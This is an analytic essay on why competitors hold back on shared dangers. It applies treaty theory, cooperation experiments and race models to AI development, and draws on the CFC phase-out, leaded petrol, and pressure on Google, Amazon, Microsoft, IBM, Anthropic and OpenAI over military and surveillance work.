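Most punishments have this weakness because they also hurt whoever carries them out. Members that impose a trade ban, for example, lose sales of their own. Threatening a ban may be worthwhile before an outsider has decided whether to join, since a tenth member would bring the other nine 36 in total. Once the outsider has refused, imposing the ban gains the members nothing unless it changes the outsider's mind. Larger temptations also require harsher punishments, which do more harm to the members imposing them and are therefore less believable.

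The same objection applies to the threat that sustains restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is to end cooperation for good after one act of cheating. If one of ten competitors cheats, the other nine would rather renegotiate than lose 26 each. Barrett argues that governments do renegotiate, and that in models that allow for this, three or more players may be unable to cooperate fully, though two patient players still can.

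Some punishments benefit those who impose them. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, had their own reason to restrict trade with non-member countries, because production would otherwise have moved there. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty designs, describes a plan by Trager and others that tries to give states a self-interested reason to restrict trade in AI products. An international body would certify states, and a state would have to restrict such trade with uncertified states to earn a certificate. A member that failed to do so would risk losing its own certificate. But the other members would have to be willing to expel it, which is hard to imagine if it were the United States or China.

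Harstad describes a subtler incentive to join, based on the length of the agreement. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Short agreements therefore discourage investment and can leave everyone worse off. Members want a long agreement when most countries have joined, but may prefer a short one when several have stayed out, in the hope of a larger group next time. A country that stays out therefore gets a worse agreement, without the members having to act against their own interest.

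Members can join a coalition without complying with its terms. Barrett thinks that a group able to deter members from leaving can also deter cheating without further measures, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. Harstad thinks compliance may be harder to secure than participation, because the others keep their promises until they notice the cheating, whereas they notice at once if a member is absent. That delay may be short for a chemical sold on the open market, but it could be long for an AI model that a company trains and uses in secret, which would make Harstad's point more important for AI.

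### Side payments and small clubs

If a penalty is too costly, the members might pay outsiders to join. In the example, a fourth competitor gives up 6 by holding back, while its restraint is worth 12 to the three members. They could pay it 7.5 and all four would be better off.

The deal doesn't last, however. The four members have 24 to share, but each of them, including those doing the paying, could get 12 by leaving while the other three carried on. Keeping all four would therefore take 48. A coalition of all ten has the same problem, because it has 300 to share and would need 360 to give each member the 36 it could get by leaving. Barrett finds that compensation alone has almost no effect on how much cooperation can last.

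Payments are more useful when the players differ. A state with little interest in a problem would lose by joining even if everyone else joined, and punishing it for staying out would be hard to defend. In Barrett's account, paying such a state's costs helps to make a penalty fair. States can also be offered something other than money, such as a security guarantee from an armed ally or, as the AI proposals in the 2025 review include, a share in the technology's benefits.

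Another approach is to start with a small club whose members deal with one another often and can return favours or retaliate. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that some countries seem to have used bilateral deals to encourage less motivated ones. The joint US–China announcement on emissions that preceded the Paris Agreement is commonly read this way. By Schelling's distinction, a small club is enough when its members can produce the benefit themselves, as with building a lighthouse, but not when outsiders can undo their restraint, as when other fleets keep hunting whales.

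Negotiators can also get everyone to join by asking for less. Barrett thinks a broad but shallow agreement can beat a narrow but deep one if the total cost of cooperation falls as more countries join. Full membership in such an agreement doesn't show that free-riding has stopped, since every member may be doing too little. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

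### Experiments with a shared danger

So far, each act of restraint has brought the same small benefit. The incentives are quite different when a catastrophe strikes only if too few hold back. Suppose there are still ten competitors and a cost of 10 for holding back, but a disaster in which everyone loses 30 will happen unless at least eight hold back. If seven others are doing so, the eighth loses 10 by joining them but avoids losing 30. Eight is therefore a stable number without any penalty. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". Zero is also stable, because a competitor that held back alone would bear the cost without preventing the disaster.

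Suppose nobody knows how many competitors must hold back to prevent disaster, and every number from six to ten is equally likely. Once five are holding back, each additional one lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. The group gains 60, but the competitor gains only 6 and gives up 10. This recreates the prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster is as bad as before. If competitors knew that the number was either eight or nine, with equal probability, the eighth and ninth to hold back would each lower the chance of disaster by 50 percentage points and gain 15 themselves, so cooperation could survive. The dividing line is three equally likely numbers, where a competitor's gain exactly equals the 10 it gives up.

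In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in a similar position. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group. Most groups failed. Even when the risk of loss was 90 percent, only about half reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version.

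When the risk of losing the money was 10 percent, it was reasonable for a group to miss the target. A player in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for a player who paid an equal share of a successful fund. At 90 percent, a player in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €4, so every member would have been better off if the group had shared the cost equally. About half the groups still missed the target, even though the players knew both the target and the risk. The later study also gave players unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, and found that they then divided the effort unfairly.

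*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether players cooperate when they don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a catastrophe. Some groups of ten knew that they needed 150 contributions, while others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even when they were unsure how much damage it would do. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* then varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around the level their theory predicted.

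*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that players still cooperated more when the location of the danger threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold.

These experiments are good tests of incentives. The researchers changed one feature of the game and kept the rest fixed, so they can identify what caused cooperation to fail. The experiments also show that people who stand to gain from cooperating often fail at it, which a model of perfectly rational players may miss. The experiments are much less informative about how often companies or governments would fail. A student risks a few tens of euros, answers to no shareholders or voters, and plays a short game against people with similar choices. The student also doesn't have years to build trust, and can't carry out inspections or write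 a treaty with penalties.

Such games are cheaper to run with AI models as the players, but the models may be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models followed more extreme strategies than human players did in idealised AI races among two to five companies.

### Two AI companies without a government

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the best case for voluntary restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They found that two companies that care only about profit can slow AI research to a safe pace without a government making them, if the risk of disaster is high enough.

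In the model, each of the two companies chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety research can handle the more capable company's AI. Once it can't, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

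Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time. If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress cancels part of its own. If the effective rate of disaster is below that figure, both companies do better by racing than by pacing, and permanent pacing cannot last. A company that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If the effective rate of disaster is above (1 − *g*)*α*, even that company gains by slowing for a while, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

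With *g* at one half, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both pacing and racing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens at that rate if a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never stops racing. The company ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. A loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make the company race.

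Their result is more hopeful than Barrett's because the danger falls on the companies themselves, and because there are only two, each able to watch and respond to the other. In the middle range of risk, the prospect of a race keeps both cooperating. That threat is credible because racing is a company's best response to a rival that has stopped cooperating, and there are no partners still cooperating whom it would hurt.

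Secrecy weakens the arrangement. If a company can hide its progress for a time *L*, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With *g* at one half, six hidden months give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see a use for embedded evaluators who track companies' unreleased models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability could make everyone less careful. Fudenberg and Koh are the better guide on this point because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond to what they later see, whereas AI companies revise their plans all the time.

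They are less convincing about the danger, because their companies know exactly where the safety threshold is. Nobody knows where it is for AI, and the student groups that couldn't locate their threshold stopped cooperating. The companies must also believe that the risk is above the lower cutoff.

### More companies, and states

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI, whoever owns it. If two companies agreed to slow down but a third that could reach the frontier stayed out of the pact, their restraint would only postpone the danger until the third company overtook them, which is the same problem as in whaling. A pact to slow down must therefore include every company that could soon take the lead, but it can leave out those far behind.

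*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race and would take 69 under a common rule. The model's settings are chosen to produce a fast race, so the 18 months is close to an assumption, and the informative result is the nearly fourfold difference. Adding more companies makes each less willing to slow down, and restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

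Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 1, stopping 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, then racing has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15*C* for a state that is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes, so that state should stop once *C* exceeds about 5.7. A state less sure of winning should stop at a lower *C*. When two states are nearly level, each is more tempted to race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other, which has a small chance of overtaking, keeps racing.

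Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards a pause because fear of AI is growing, and they cite open letters and opinion polls. Such letters and polls are weak evidence of what a government would risk in a contest with a rival. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

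Two states may have good reason to join an agreement that later becomes too expensive to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a hypothetical pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Each watches for a secret project by the other and must have time to respond if it finds one. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring each side needs. After 18.9 months in this example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

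Gan's figures are illustrative, and he leaves out the chance that inspectors will learn military secrets, which would be a further drawback of monitoring. The figures still pose a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development for five years. Freezing the number of chips as well would delay the problem, but the same chips serve paying customers, so both countries would give up revenue as well as research.

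## When a limit becomes profitable: the phase-out of CFCs

A competitor that expects to profit from a limit needs no penalty or payment to accept it. In the 1980s the American chemical company DuPont came to expect to profit from a limit on its own product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont was the world's largest maker of these cheap, non-toxic chemicals, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. But CFCs destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont fought limits on CFCs for about twelve years, backed an international limit in 1986, and announced in 1988 that it would phase out production.

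### The aerosol ban

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with help from company officials. Smith (1998), in a study of the ethics of DuPont's strategy, puts its 1985 shares at 50 percent of the American market and 27 percent of the world's. Yet CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, or 2 percent of DuPont's sales.

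In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont replied that the theory was unproven and asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research. It also publicly promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Smith thinks this promise helped stall regulation.

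Some companies that bought CFCs began to give them up before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other large companies followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most aerosol uses in 1978. American consumption fell by half, and DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business. European governments rejected a ban, so DuPont's European rivals went on selling to makers of spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American action. The action also left them with too many factories, which held prices down for more than a decade.

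From 1980 DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls and argued that any new ones should be international. It had already identified several substitutes, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. Smith's figures for its spending on them follow the threat of regulation closely:

| Period | Threat of new limits | DuPont's spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
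| 1974–1979 | High, with the aerosol ban under way | $3–4 million a year |
| Early 1980s | Low, after milder ozone forecasts and a change of president | Nothing |
| After the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 | Rising | $5 million |
| By 1993 | A phase-out already in force | More than $500 million in total |

### DuPont changes sides

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted a loss of that size or yet knew whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran their own models and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group concluded that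 strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September, DuPont publicly endorsed an international limit.

The company also expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, which had become a low-margin commodity. It projected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the engineering skill or the capital to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were freely available, so only governments could create the market. Once CFCs became scarce, most customers could afford to switch. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 of refrigerant, for example, a tenfold rise in the refrigerant's price would add $18, or 3 percent.

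DuPont still wanted a slow transition, over 20 to 30 years rather than the ten that the EPA proposed, and it supported the 1987 treaty partly because American law might have been stricter. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the critical case study *Du Pont*). On 15 March an international panel of scientists, whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. It was still making some in 1995, and said the US government had asked it to.

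### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Its original text, published in Britain as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), bound nobody until at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The second condition meant that no large consumer had to cut back while most of the others stayed out. The treaty met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

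The first limits were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. But the members had to review the science at least every four years, and they could tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote if the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. Such a decision binds even the members that voted against it. Governments could therefore sign before the science was settled, while companies had good reason to expect tighter limits. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

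Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect. From 1993 a member that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them as its own consumption, so those exports used up part of its allowance at home. The treaty provided for later bans on products containing CFCs and allowed an exemption for any outsider that obeyed the limits and reported its data. Such penalties on outsiders can make joining the better choice. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett argues that the sanctions were so credible that members never had to use them.

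In at least one case, however, threats were necessary. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, reports that Russia openly violated the treaty and changed its behaviour only in response to large compensation programmes and threats of trade sanctions. Both came from outside the treaty's procedure for dealing with violations. Members designed that procedure after accepting most of their commitments, and governments that feared strong enforcement would agree only to a weak procedure.

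Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. In the 1987 text, the signatories promised to "facilitate" aid to these countries but created no fund. Developing countries' governments argued that industrial countries, which consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs, had caused the problem. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to pay into a Multilateral Fund, and by May 2023 contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. Funding is still disputed. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel estimated that 2027 to 2029 would require between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones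 de dólares* (2026).

### Results

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone* reports that world production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010. All 198 parties have ratified the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat says the phase-out is 99 percent complete. It expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world.

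The Antarctic ozone hole varies too much from year to year for any single season to show whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO (2026)), while unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. Scientists at NASA and NOAA (2026), the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

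The treaty's main remaining gap is an exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that little would escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) finds that about 3.6 percent escapes, compared with 0.5 percent in its reference case. MIT reported that at the higher rate the ozone layer would recover in 2073 instead of 2066. An exemption that seems harmless can therefore become a significant problem once the main limit works.

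### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it had followed the science. Heckert recalled that the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and another official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing supports this account, since the panel's report was the main change between Heckert's letter and the announcement. But science explains DuPont's position in 1986 less well, because the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. DuPont's own models gave it a reason to stop CFC production from growing, and it first proposed a freeze.

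Fear of American regulation better explains DuPont's actions in 1986. DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban what happened when only American producers faced a limit, and its managers expected another one. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. Fear of lawsuits over skin cancer could also have encouraged that support, but neither they nor Smith offers evidence that it did.

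DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so the popular story that it gave up CFCs because the patents were about to run out is wrong. The company expected to profit from new substitutes, though Maxwell and Briscoe's account of the decision depends partly on what its officials chose to tell them. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. This is unlikely, because Smith's figures show that its spending on substitute research reached the company's normal level only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

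The early 1980s are the best test of these explanations. DuPont had poor margins on CFCs and a list of possible substitutes, yet it stopped researching them because no law was coming. Expected profit therefore wasn't enough to make it abandon CFCs. The threat of law gave the substitutes a market, and the prospect of selling them gave DuPont a reason to support an international law instead of fighting it. The science made the threat credible and later sped up the phase-out.

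DuPont's later conduct fits this explanation. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation. In 1991, when its substitutes were further along, its executives urged the EPA to move faster. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager's later explanation that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". By then the company was backing limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs. Its spin-off Chemours invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. The Intercept (2018) found that Chemours also sought the EPA's help in holding off more environmentally friendly options.

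The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and mandated an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute then in production.

### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol is a useful contrast because DuPont also made the lead additive. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who later helped to invent CFCs, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl company to sell it. Several workers at the first plants died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 doctors warned a government conference that exhaust fumes would endanger the public. The industry paid for most of the research on the subject for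 about the next forty years. The US government ordered the first cuts in lead content in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Lead additives had as few producers as CFCs, so a small number of producers does not by itself lead to agreement. Unlike the CFC makers, the additive makers had no profitable substitute to sell. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol by processing it further or adding alcohol, but the money would then go to refiners and distillers. Ethyl had also built its whole business on the additive, whereas CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

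DuPont joined Ethyl in challenging the 1973 lead cuts in court, and they lost in 1976. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's later position on CFCs partly to Irving Shapiro, who became its chief executive in 1974 and preferred working with regulators to fighting them. But DuPont continued the lead case under Shapiro, which suggests that his attitude mattered less than whether the company had something else to sell.

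Carmakers' pursuit of profit eventually helped to end leaded petrol. To meet American limits on exhaust fumes, they began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in the 1975 model year. Lead ruins a converter, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol on sale everywhere. Lead producers went on selling abroad. One of the last, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to win contracts for its lead additive.

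### Could a limit on AI pay?

DuPont came to want a limit on CFCs because it had a substitute to sell, few companies could compete with it, the limit would also apply to its foreign rivals, and the law was likely to change anyway. AI companies meet some of these conditions better than they meet others.

AI companies' existing models could serve as the substitute for more powerful ones. If businesses will need years to make full use of current models, a company barred from training a more powerful one could sell today's more widely and save the cost of training. But rivals would catch up to a fixed limit and then compete on price. DuPont expected regulation to turn a cheap commodity into a specialty product, whereas a cap on AI capability would probably turn a specialty product into a cheap commodity.

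An AI model that its maker can show is safe would be a closer match. If governments allowed only such models in hospitals, banks and power grids, companies with the best safety research could charge more for their models. They would also face accusations of using rules to shut out competitors. The technical problem is also harder than DuPont's, because nobody yet knows how to show that an AI system far more capable than today's is safe. DuPont knew which chemicals were promising and mostly had to work out how to make them at scale.

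The harm CFCs did to the ozone layer was a side effect, so a substitute could remove it and still cool a refrigerator. With AI, much of the danger comes from abilities that customers pay for, such as writing software, doing research and working without supervision, so a safer product may be less useful. AI companies also differ in how much money they could afford to lose. Alphabet resembles DuPont because it earns most of its money outside AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Ethyl.

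Few companies can train the most capable AI models, just as few could make CFC substitutes. But customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals at the border, while anyone can copy a model that its maker has put online. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would therefore work better on advanced chips than on models.

AI companies want any limits to apply equally to their competitors, as DuPont did. DuPont demanded international rules for six years before it backed any limit, and the demand mainly served as an argument for delay. In 1986 it said it would accept a freeze on production at existing levels, and it soon began spending heavily on substitutes for CFCs. An AI company that asks for common rules can likewise show that it is serious by naming a limit it would accept and investing in what it would sell under that limit.

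American AI companies face a much weaker threat of law while President Trump opposes a slowdown. AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole, a single frightening measurement that broke the political deadlock before scientists had agreed on the hole's cause. Pressure could instead come from another industry, as it did with leaded petrol. Banks and insurers, for example, might press for limits if they expected to lose more from AI-assisted attacks than they gained from using the same models.

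## Pressure on a single company from its staff, customers and government

DuPont gave up CFCs when it expected a law that would also bind its rivals. Without such a law, people who want a company to hold back can still put pressure on that company alone. Staff can leave, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can vote against the management, and a government can withhold contracts. The same groups can also push a company towards less restraint, as the US government did with Anthropic in 2026.

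### Who can put pressure on a company

Employees have the most power when few other people can do their work and a rival would hire them immediately. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Few protests by technology workers have succeeded so completely, but this one defeated a board whose duty was to the company's mission rather than its investors, so employees with this much power may not use it for restraint.

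Even employees who are difficult to replace find it hard to act together. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, but resigning means giving up a salary and often shares, and one resignation seldom stops a project. Employees who would leave only if many colleagues left too face a coordination problem known as a stag hunt.

Customers have power if they can switch easily and don't want the disputed feature. Shoppers could pick another brand of spray can, which helps explain why Johnson Wax dropped CFCs before any law required it. A police force that wants facial recognition won't boycott a company for selling it.

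Shareholders can replace a company's board, but they seldom want the company to give up revenue. In May 2019, a proposal that Amazon stop selling its facial recognition software to governments received 2.4 percent of shareholders' votes. A milder proposal, for an independent study of the software's risks, received 27.5 percent. Jeff Bezos held only about 16 percent of the votes, so most other shareholders must have opposed both.

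A damaged reputation hurts a company mainly through how its staff, customers and government react. The damage can force the company to respond within days, but a change of wording may be enough to satisfy critics until attention moves elsewhere.

A government acting only as a customer can withdraw only its own business, which may be a small share of a large company's sales. But a government can also make rules that affect the company's dealings with everyone else.

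### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

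A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge was narrower than the letter's demand, because Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The concession cost Google little money. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, and although leaked emails showed executives hoping for as much as $250 million a year, even that was less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. Google's engineers could easily find other jobs, and nobody in government was threatening to punish the company for leaving. That October, Google also stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some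 of the required security certifications, so it may have had little chance of winning.

The Defense Department found other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of Maven, and the weapons start-up Anduril also worked on it. In 2024 the army gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the system that grew out of the project. Google's staff had changed who did the work and perhaps delayed it, but the United States did not give up the capability.

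In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims including national security. Two competitors had already loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI dropped its general ban in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to the US military that November.

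The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google could delete it without asking anyone, and by 2025 keeping it would have meant giving up far more than in 2018. Google had already returned to large military contracts in 2022, when it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

Google's staff had also become less able to put pressure on the company. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that layoffs had made workers more cautious and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A promise that staff win through pressure is likely to last only while they have enough power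 to win it again.

### Three pauses on facial recognition

Over four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies limited their facial recognition business. Researchers had already shown that such software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

| Company | What it stopped | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
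| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition to anyone | In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million British contract for a biometrics platform that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of its Rekognition face-matching software, for one year | In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments until a national law governed the technology | Congress passed no such law in the following years, and in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to its OpenAI cloud service |

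IBM's promise covered the most customers but depended on the phrase "general-purpose". When journalists asked about the British contract, IBM replied that the platform was not a general-purpose product. Amazon's pause was narrower. In January 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to find things like weapons and nudity in images. Amazon said this did not break its pause, which covered matching faces in criminal investigations. Microsoft's pledge left out federal agencies. Days after Microsoft made it, the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that the company had tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

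The two pauses on sales to police outlasted Google's broader weapons pledge in one respect, since Amazon and Microsoft extended them after public attention had faded. The pauses also cost little, because police face matching was a tiny part of either company's revenue, and resuming sales would have risked a new scandal for little money. But police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, whose chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Clearview had little other business to protect, so bad publicity gave it much less reason to stop.

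### Anthropic and the Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own.

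Anthropic had accepted military work under a contract worth up to $200 million over two years, and its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two remaining limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply it without the limits. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. Amodei refused, and pointed out in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026) that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

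On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Defense Department formalized the designation in early March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and investors raised similar concerns. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times what its defence contract could have brought in each year. Most of the government's power over Anthropic thus came from its influence over the company's other customers.

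OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department on the same day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it shared both of Anthropic's limits and thought the government should not designate Anthropic. It had asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or official policy already required human control.

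OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce because it would run the models on its own cloud service, with its own safety filters and staff involved. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic had no way to enforce its limits. The contract's wording on surveillance was weaker because it covered "private information", which left out location and browsing data that the government could buy from brokers.

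Customers called for boycotts of ChatGPT, OpenAI staff objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman went back to the Defense Department, and by 2 March they had agreed on language prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him telling employees that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Public pressure improved a clause within three days but did not stop the deal.

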